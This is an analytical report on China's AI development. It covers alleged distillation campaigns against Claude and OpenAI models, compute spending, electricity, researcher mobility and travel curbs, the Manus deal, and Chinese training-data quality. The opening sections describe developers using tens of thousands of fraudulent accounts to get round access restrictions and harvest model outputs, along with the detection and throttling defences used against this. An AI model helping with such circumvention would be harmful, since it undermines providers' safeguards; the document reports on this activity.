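In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

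Anthropic next accused Alibaba. It told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added more companies and much higher numbers:

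| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The growth since February may partly reflect better detection.

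Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and says that users saw Claude's answers presented as Kimi's. If so, those customers' data, including passwords and company documents, went to a foreign competitor.

Most of the evidence for these allegations is in Anthropic's own records. The company says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for tighter export controls, although that doesn't make them false.

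Even if the counts are accurate, they are only weak evidence of how much the models improved, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges were used for training. But the amounts are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, and that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

The accused companies have said little to reporters. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about its published papers, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about distillation and its delayed GLM-5.5. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict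 the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view is easier to support because distillation can't explain the savings in V4's attention, which anyone can verify by running the published model. But DeepSeek's researchers expect the lag to grow without distillation, which suggests it is an important factor.

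### How US companies tightened access

Anthropic has made Claude's outputs less useful for training a student model. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer models limit how customers can alter earlier parts of a conversation. The company also looks for patterns typical of distillation, blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It may require users it suspects to prove their identity.

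By October, Anthropic said that these measures had cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The company claimed that its detection system wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 cases. The measures still cost it revenue and risked disrupting legitimate customers. Anthropic urged other US companies to adopt similar defences, because otherwise the activity would move to the least protected model.

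Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models in November after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin). Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed, which an anonymous source blamed partly on the safeguards against distillation. The delay is some of the best evidence that the safeguards work and that Z.ai had been relying on distillation.

The new limits came at the same time as the US rule on overseas data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Washington and the US laboratories as clamping down together on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The two restrictions reinforce each other, since a company that can no longer learn from a stronger model needs more chips to discover the same things itself.

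Z.ai first responded by getting more out of a smaller model. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters (The Business Times).

### Do the savings help US developers just as much?

Chinese and American developers mostly adopt the same efficiency improvements, which leaves the gap in computing power unchanged. If two companies both learn to train the same model with half the computing power, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much computing power available.

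Chinese developers' openness makes this more likely. Anyone can read how DeepSeek compresses attention, whereas the leading US companies publish much less about their best models. Chinese developers did not invent mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek's report compares its design with GShard, a Google system. In October, the US start-up Reflection AI released Beam, which uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time.

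Developers in allied countries also benefit from Chinese research. South Korea's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3's efficiency to estimate that 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200s would allow about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training. It also draws on Moonshot's findings for the design of the model's attention. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model's successor, does the same, with a budget of 70 days on 512 B200s.

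Distillation is different because it helps the follower much more than the leader. A simple model shows how much that could matter. Call a developer's chips, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, its effective compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with one k-th as much reaches the same level

ln k / ln g years later

If g and k are both 10, the follower is a year behind, even when it learns every new method immediately. If distillation gives it a threefold saving that the leader doesn't get, k falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months. That is close to the measured lag, but the growth rate is an assumption, and other values would also fit.

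Chinese developers can also only train their models on the outputs of models they can access. Epoch AI points out that US companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, and use them to speed up their own research. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

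## How do Chinese developers compare on money and electricity?

Chinese AI developers have much less money than their US rivals, but more electricity than their chips can use. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance may together invest about $138 billion in 2026, roughly a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest. The shortage of chips seems to limit the three Chinese companies more than the shortage of cash. Start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax depend much more on money from investors.

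### Capital spending in 2026

Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lasting assets, such as data centres and the chips inside them. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan between July and September 2026, up 60 percent from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). That is $7.5 billion at Alibaba's own exchange rate of 6.70 yuan to the dollar. The four US companies plan to spend $725 billion over the whole year, according to 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). This averages $45 billion per company per quarter, six times Alibaba's spending.

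The table uses one exchange rate throughout. Alibaba's figure for the year is double its spending from April to September, and Tencent's is its spending in the first nine months scaled up to twelve.

| Company | July to September 2026 | Whole of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | about $35 billion |
| Tencent | $12.1 billion | about $33 billion |
| ByteDance | – | up to $70 billion |
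| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together | about $181 billion (a quarter of the annual plan) | $725 billion |

Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, Fortune reported in October, which is more than the three Chinese companies combined.

ByteDance's figure is the least certain. By May the company had raised its 2026 budget by at least 25 percent, with a larger share for domestic chips (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). The $70 billion is the most it was discussing in September, before Washington restricted overseas data centres. If it spends only half of that, the American lead grows from about 5:1 to 7:1.

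Capex is also an imperfect measure of what a company spends on AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example. Chinese firms rent much of their computing power abroad, and when one rents chips in Malaysia, the investment generally appears in the accounts of the data centre's owner. Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capex from July to September but paid only 65.1 billion in cash for it. It also made large advance payments for computing power, which it counted under operating cash flow, according to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*.

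Prices distort the comparison in the other direction. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to more expensive chip components. Buyers in mainland China now pay three times as much for an H200 server, which raises their capex without adding computing power.

### Can the big companies keep paying?

The three companies can keep spending for several years, though AI is already reducing their profits. Tencent's free cash flow was negative from July to September, as its investments and other payments exceeded the cash from its operations by 69.1 billion yuan. Its adjusted operating profit fell 6 percent. Without its AI products, that profit would have risen 8 percent, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Tencent expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline.

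Alibaba is spending faster than it planned to. It had promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure, and it spent more than 118 billion in the six months to September (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Quarterly profit fell 76% in the first half of that period (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*). Net income tripled in the following quarter, but much of the rebound came from gains on investments.

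The earnings of each part of Alibaba are a better guide. From July to September, its AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. The cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion, which didn't quite cover that loss, so Alibaba still depends on its older businesses to pay for its models. The company's free cash outflow that quarter was 34.5 billion yuan. At the end of June it had about 475 billion in cash and other liquid investments, enough for more than three years at that rate, and it raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares in August. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

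ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its profit margin has fallen from 26 percent in 2023 to about 17 percent. At that pace, profit won't cover $70 billion of capex, so ByteDance is borrowing. It asked banks for $20 billion, received offers of more than $30 billion, and settled on $29.6 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. The initial interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark, down from 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, coordinated the deal.

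A company that can borrow that much, more cheaply than before, isn't short of money in any ordinary sense. When Wu warned in November that Alibaba might lower its investment targets, he cited changing rules about computing power as the reason. Low Chinese capex is therefore partly a result of the chip shortage, and listing it as a separate disadvantage counts some of the same problem twice.

### Why private investment figures mislead

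The Stanford AI Index 2026 puts private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, a ratio of 24 to one. This gap is much wider than the one in capital spending, mainly because the Index counts money that investors put into AI companies but not what established companies, such as ByteDance, spend from their own profits. ByteDance's profit for six months is larger than the Chinese total.

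The $12 billion figure for private investment also leaves out most state money. China's national venture fund has a target of $138 billion, which includes money it aims to raise from local governments and private investors. The fund should run for 20 years, an average of about $7 billion a year, and it covers several industries besides AI. Adding the full $138 billion to one year of Chinese AI spending would therefore overstate that spending.

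Local government support is even harder to count. Local governments invest in start-ups, build computing centres and help companies with rent and electricity. Anhui's subsidies for the winners of its AI competition are a small example. Some of this money produces useful research, but some pays companies to move from one province to another, so even if someone could calculate the total, it would overstate how much local support helps the best models.

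The 24-to-one ratio is still informative about start-ups, which have no income from a search engine or messaging app. Chan lists limited capital and export controls among the reasons Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lack computing power.

Allied governments are not obviously doing better. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Union plans to spend about €30 billion on seven large AI computing centres. That is roughly half of what ByteDance was considering spending in a single year, and the EU will spread it over several years. Money is more useful to European developers in one respect, because European developers, unlike Chinese ones, can legally spend it on the best Nvidia chips.

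### What did Zhipu and MiniMax gain from going public?

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Both were small businesses with large losses. Their prospectuses show the following results for 2024:

| Company | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | about $43 million | about $410 million |
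| MiniMax | about $31 million | about $465 million |

About half of MiniMax's loss came from a rise in the value of shares it had promised to earlier investors. Accounting rules count this rise as a loss, but it uses no cash. Even without that charge, the company lost about $8 for every dollar of revenue. Zhipu's loss came mostly from real spending, much of it on research and the computing power it requires.

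Losses of this kind are normal for companies that train large models, including American ones, but American investors will put in far more before the losses end. The proceeds of both Hong Kong listings would barely pay for ten days of Alibaba's capital spending at its latest rate, plus a few days of Tencent's.

However, going public has made it easier to raise more money. By September, Zhipu had started raising $5 billion, about nine times what it raised in its listing, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). It is selling shares and convertible bonds, which investors can later exchange for shares. If it succeeds, money will limit Zhipu less than it did in 2025, and the company will face the same chip shortage as Alibaba.

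DeepSeek shows that a start-up can also get by without selling shares to the public. Having the state as a part-owner makes its finances more secure, but much harder to compare with those of a company that publishes accounts.

### How much more electricity does China have?

China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, over twice as much as the United States. Consumption grew by about 5 percent, or 500 billion kilowatt-hours. This increase was more than twice what all data centres in the United States used in 2024, which the International Energy Agency puts at about 180 billion kilowatt-hours.

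China also builds power stations much faster than the United States. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to its National Energy Administration, while US official statistics show about 50 gigawatts of new large-scale capacity. This nearly nine-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference in useful output, because more than four-fifths of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce far below their maximum for much of the year. Data centres need power around the clock, but China has a large fleet of coal plants to fall back on and keeps building more.

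Average industrial electricity prices in China and the United States are fairly close, but data centres can get much cheaper power in Chinese provinces that have a lot of it and few factories. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The discount lowered the price to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of around 9 cents for American industry. These provinces are far from the big coastal cities, but the distance hardly matters for training AI models.

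The wait for a grid connection may be a bigger problem in the United States than the price of electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power plant completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after requesting a connection. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned that large new data centres in northern Virginia could wait up to seven years to be connected. Some US developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. In China, state-owned grid companies often build lines before there is demand for them, so connections should be quicker, though comparable national figures are hard to find.

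### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Plentiful power makes inefficient chips easier to use, but the savings are small. Take the cluster of 10,000 Nvidia B200s, which draws 10 megawatts, and the 30,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs that would match it on paper, which draw 21. Over a year of continuous use, before cooling and networking, the electricity would cost:

10,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $7.9 million for the B200s in the United States

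21,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.056 ≈ $10.3 million for the Ascends in a subsidised Chinese province

So even at the subsidised price, the Chinese operator pays more for the same amount of computing. That price would have to be less than half the American one to offset the difference in efficiency.

But electricity is a minor cost next to the chips. In mainland China, an H200 in an eight-chip server costs about 750,000 yuan, or $112,000. The chip and its share of the server use roughly 11,400 kilowatt-hours a year, so paying 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 9 saves the owner about $390 a year. The chip's price has risen by around $75,000 in the past year, which equals nearly 200 years of those savings.

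Power matters more when a developer can't get enough of it at any price. An American company that has chips in storage but no grid connection loses months, while a Chinese company could probably plug them in sooner. China could therefore build very large clusters of Ascend chips without hitting the power limits a US developer would face.

But Huawei can't make nearly enough Ascend chips to use the available power. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, together they would need about 2 gigawatts, or 17 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is less than 4 percent of the growth in China's electricity use in 2025.

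## Where do China's AI researchers come from, and can they leave?

China has more AI researchers than its supply of chips can support, and it trains most of them itself. More than half of the people credited on DeepSeek's main papers appear never to have worked or studied at a foreign institution. The United States still employs many of the best researchers from China, and most of those who were there in 2019 have stayed. But Beijing has become more worried about losing people and companies. In 2026 it reportedly began to require some AI staff at private companies to ask permission before travelling abroad, and it forced Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

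### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue that records which institutions authors name on their publications. In June 2026 they published an update through Stanford University's Hoover Institution, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

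| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with US experience had spent only one year there.

The 2026 percentages leave out 85 people whose affiliations are unknown. The share who had worked only in China would be 65 percent if all 85 had done so and 41 percent if none had. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent, because the people without known affiliations in the 2025 study had published very little and were likely junior staff.

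Mistaken identity is a bigger problem, because many Chinese researchers share the same name in the Latin alphabet and a catalogue can easily merge their careers. The 2025 study's list of US employers includes Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely places to learn to train language models. The study also lists one of R1's core contributors as working for the British arm of a drug-research company. It shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although public accounts place his career in China.

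Such errors mostly give people foreign jobs they never had, so the real share of home-grown researchers is probably higher than the table shows. OpenAlex can also miss a foreign degree that produced no publications, which would make the table's share too high. But College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Study?* checked the team's biographies by hand and found few links to American universities. The author expected the team's professors to have trained in the West, but most had not.

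### What authorship says about skill

A list of authors is a rough guide to who can build a frontier model. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 report, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The list doesn't show who kept 2,048 chips running for two months or who decided which experiments to drop. The leading US companies publish so little about their best models that many of their most useful people may have no recent papers.

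Citation counts have similar problems. Zegart and Johnston reject the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced researchers, partly because its authors had a median of 249 citations, not far below the 338 of the team behind OpenAI's o1. Merged careers would inflate DeepSeek's figure. A year later the median for DeepSeek's larger pool had reached 681, which the update attributes partly to other researchers citing DeepSeek's own work from 2025. Those citations resulted from the models' success, so they can't help explain it.

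The models themselves are better evidence of the researchers' ability. The people who designed V4's attention and made it work at that size are clearly capable of frontier research, wherever they studied. Experience with very large training runs is harder to get in China because those runs require very large numbers of chips.

### Do Chinese researchers in America go home?

The best-known data on where AI researchers work comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo built from papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. MacroPolo sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and treated the country of each author's first degree as their country of origin. Of the sample, 29 percent came from China and 20 percent from the United States, but 59 percent worked at US institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones.

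By the 2022 conference, nearly half of the authors came from China. Chinese institutions employed 28 percent of the sample, and American institutions employed 42 percent. The figures are now mostly of historical interest because the conference took place just as ChatGPT came out.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had come from China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, these results are consistent with a true rate of return of about 5 to 17 percent. The share who stayed is close to the earlier pattern. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to research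 summarised in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

The Hoover update found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, but the two studies started from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were in the United States and tracked where they went. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it is unsurprising that most were in China. Someone who left Tsinghua for Stanford and then joined Google would not be on a DeepSeek paper. The Hoover data therefore shows that DeepSeek can find good people in China, but it is poor evidence that the United States fails to keep the researchers it trains.

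The 87 percent figure covers only people who had already reached the United States by 2019, so it misses students who would once have gone and now don't. Sheehan and Zhuang think a larger share of good Chinese researchers are staying in China, though they call the data limited.

The few who return can matter a great deal. One of the ten returnees was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. Another founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

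### Why people stay or leave

US policy has pushed some Chinese researchers away. From 2018, visa renewals became slow and uncertain, and officials discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that border officers had questioned Chinese graduate students and turned some away. The suspicion comes partly from China's intelligence law, which obliges citizens to support intelligence work.

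The Trump administration has sent mixed signals since then. In May 2025 it said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", but in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students could come. In September it imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B work visas, though foreign graduates already in the country can generally avoid it. The follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang is too early to show the effects of these changes.

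Pay mostly favors the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Early that year, DeepSeek advertised jobs for AGI researchers at up to about 1.5 million yuan (roughly $210,000) a year. The advertised salary understates what top researchers can earn in China, because stars don't apply through job advertisements and well-known returnees can expect far more. But no Chinese start-up had the money to match the largest American offers.

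Senior jobs can attract people whom pay alone would not. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed team, and in December Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Ten years ago, a researcher who moved back to China usually gave up the chance to work on the most advanced models. Chinese companies are now a few months behind, so returning does much less harm to a researcher's career.

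The United States depends heavily on researchers from China. In the 2019 sample, 27 percent of researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China, compared with 31 percent from the United States. By 2022 the Chinese share was 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. When Meta announced the first 11 recruits to its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, seven had first degrees from Chinese universities. An American laboratory would be in serious trouble if it lost everyone from China, whereas DeepSeek would still have most of its staff without the researchers who have American experience.

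America's allies in Europe were losing researchers, mostly to the same American employers. Europe produced 17 percent of the authors in the 2019 sample but employed only 10 percent. The tracker's headline figures don't show how many of those working in Europe came from China, so they can't establish whether European laboratories depend on Chinese researchers as much as American ones do.

### What are the travel limits?

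Beijing began in 2025 by advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without forbidding it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign trips.

By May 2026 some of them needed approval as well. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources in a report republished by ThePrint, said the requirement covered founders, executives and researchers at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, so the list could include a junior researcher with rare knowledge and leave out a senior manager. The sources didn't know how many people the requirement covered. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

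In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave China, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, this was not a general ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time.

Claims about passports are less well supported. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that top researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, and cites the Bloomberg report from May. But ThePrint's copy of that report mentions this only at state-owned companies. The earlier reports about DeepSeek employees' passports make it plausible that other AI companies do the same, but don't establish it.

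### Is there a law behind them?

No published rule requires AI researchers at private companies to get permission before they travel. The closest thing is a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, four months after Bloomberg first reported the approvals. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other national departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if two conditions apply:

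- the person has violated rules such as those on export control or the import and export of technology;
- the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

The regulation sets no time limit for these bans. For other offences, such as illegal activity abroad that harms national security, a ban lasts from six months to three years.

Lawyers and other specialists disagree about how far Article 4 goes. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the authorities can't stop someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security body, thinks Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even where nobody has broken a specific export-control rule. Article 4's wording supports Song and Guan's reading, since it makes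 a violation a condition of the ban.

In practice, the narrower reading may protect people less than it seems to. The authorities must give a banned person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that the terms were vague and gave officials a "wide remit". An older law also allows exit bans on broader national security grounds. An employer that keeps someone's passport can also stop them leaving without a formal ban. Song and Guan treat this as an internal matter, legally separate from an order that border officers enforce.

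Article 4 could become much more important if the export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October take effect. An engineer who helps to install a restricted model on a foreign server without a licence may then have committed the kind of violation the article requires. Song and Guan already advise technology companies to consider whether remote access, or even a conversation abroad, could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

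### How Beijing undid the Manus deal

Manus is a software agent that browses the web and writes reports. The start-up that developed it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, then became a Singaporean company that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company in December for $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation.

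In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to the Financial Times. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds in the spring. By August, Meta was about to unwind it completely, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported. Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had produced on the platform since the sale.

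The company resumed independent operations under its original founders at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described its ownership as still unresolved, with Tencent possibly the largest shareholder. In June, early investors including Tencent had planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and it had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

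Press accounts of the order cite national security but don't name the law Beijing used to block an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The exit bans suggest Beijing also had practical leverage, because a founder who can't leave China has little reason to fight its government. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called the outcome a "rare unwinding" of a cross-border deal.

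Companies that follow Manus abroad will face more explicit rules. Since 1 July, a State Council regulation has defined foreign investment by Chinese companies more broadly and put such investments under supervision from start to finish, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*. Song and Guan advise companies to get legal checks before they move a core team abroad or sell control to a buyer who will take the technology out of China.

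### Do the controls keep skill in China?

No published data can answer this. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures end in 2025, before the main restrictions began. According to Bloomberg, Beijing is partly trying to stop technology from leaking, and if it succeeds, outsiders will have little to measure.

The controls probably work best on founders and companies. The Manus case showed Chinese founders and investors that moving a start-up to Singapore doesn't mean it can be sold to an American buyer. Some investors may now put less money into Chinese start-ups if they can't count on a foreign sale.

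The controls could easily encourage ordinary researchers to leave China or stay abroad. A new graduate is unlikely to be on the list, so one who wants an international career has a reason to leave before becoming important enough to need permission. Bloomberg has raised the same possibility in its reports. Researchers already abroad also have more to lose by returning, especially if they have children at school overseas and the family would need official approval to travel.

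Only about one in ten of the Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 had returned by 2025, so discouraging returns would hardly change the size of China's AI workforce. It could still be a serious mistake, because one of those who did return went on to build Kimi. The best argument for Beijing's policy is that China now trains enough researchers to do without most returnees, and DeepSeek's author lists support it. But the same lists show that researchers with US experience are the company's most cited group, although some of those citations may belong to other people with the same names.

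## Is there a shortage of good Chinese-language training data?

Good Chinese text is scarce on the open web, but this has probably done little to slow China's leading developers. They also train on English, code and mathematics, and much of the skill a model gains in one language carries over to others. Facts carry over less well, so the shortage matters most when models answer factual questions about China.

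A data shortage can mean at least three things: too little Chinese text in total, too little that is well written and free of spam, or too little specialist data, such as medical records and readings from factory machines. China could have one of these shortages without the others. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) claims that the country is "running out of high-quality Chinese-language training data". But its main figure, that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, measures only the quantity of text.

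### How much of the web is in Chinese?

The 1.3 percent figure comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys websites. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts sites rather than pages, so a blog with ten pages counts as much as a news site with a million. *What languages does the web speak?*, by the data company Dataprovider, puts Chinese at roughly 10 percent. The two companies' figures for English are nearly the same, so the Chinese figure must depend heavily on which sites a survey includes.

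Common Crawl is a better guide, because developers train on it. This non-profit has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes about 20 terabytes of text a month. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each crawl contains about 9 terabytes of English and 1 terabyte of Chinese. For comparison, the table includes estimates of internet users by language from *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), which credits them to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency.

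| What the figure counts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 25.9% | 19.4% |
| Websites (Dataprovider) | 51% | about 10% |
| Common Crawl | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Websites (W3Techs) | 49.5% | 1.3% |

Relative to the number of users, Common Crawl has about six and a half times as much English as Chinese. But Common Crawl admits that its data "has always been biased towards English content". China's .cn isn't among the 16 most common domain endings in the statistics from Common Crawl (2026), although Spain's .es is, with 0.75 percent of pages. Many Chinese sites use .com, but the crawler probably also misses a good deal of the Chinese web. A company that runs its own crawler inside China can probably collect more.

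A terabyte of text is also small by the standards of frontier training. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes. If it makes about 0.6 tokens, one crawl contains

10¹² ÷ 3 × 0.6 ≈ 200 billion tokens

of Chinese. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, over 160 times as many. Later crawls add new pages as well as repeats, and researchers have built larger collections. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) contains 3.8 terabytes, or about 760 billion tokens by the same calculation, but that is still only about 2 percent of V4-Pro's training data. Unless DeepSeek has a huge private store of Chinese text, most of what it trains on must be something else.

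### How much survives cleaning?

Much of the Chinese text in Common Crawl is spam. Zhang and colleagues sampled the crawl from each February from 2021 to 2026, extracted the most frequent phrases, and used a model to sort them into categories. In 2026, pornography, gambling and other unwanted material made up 79.5 percent of what they counted, up from 38 percent a year earlier.

These percentages are shares of recurring strings of at least three characters, not of pages. Spam sites repeat the same long phrases, so the share of bad pages is probably lower. One crawl per year is also not enough to distinguish a trend from an unusual month.

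US developers have the same problem. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers found that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from spam, gambling and pornography sites. In January 2026, users reported that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was inserting Chinese gambling phrases into its output.

Developers can remove most of this pollution. CulturaX, a widely used open collection, combines text from two older ones, OSCAR and mC4. Zhang and colleagues found pollution rates of 83.4 percent in the Chinese part of OSCAR and 25.4 percent in mC4, but only 3.4 percent in CulturaX. The rate was below 1 percent in the five cleanest Chinese collections.

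Cleaning removes a lot of text, as *ChineseWebText* (2023) shows. *ChineseWebText* used rules to extract Chinese text, remove duplicates, and discard advertisements and toxic pages. A language model then scored the quality of each remaining document. This produced 1.4 terabytes of text, of which only 600 gigabytes, or 43 percent, met a stricter quality threshold.

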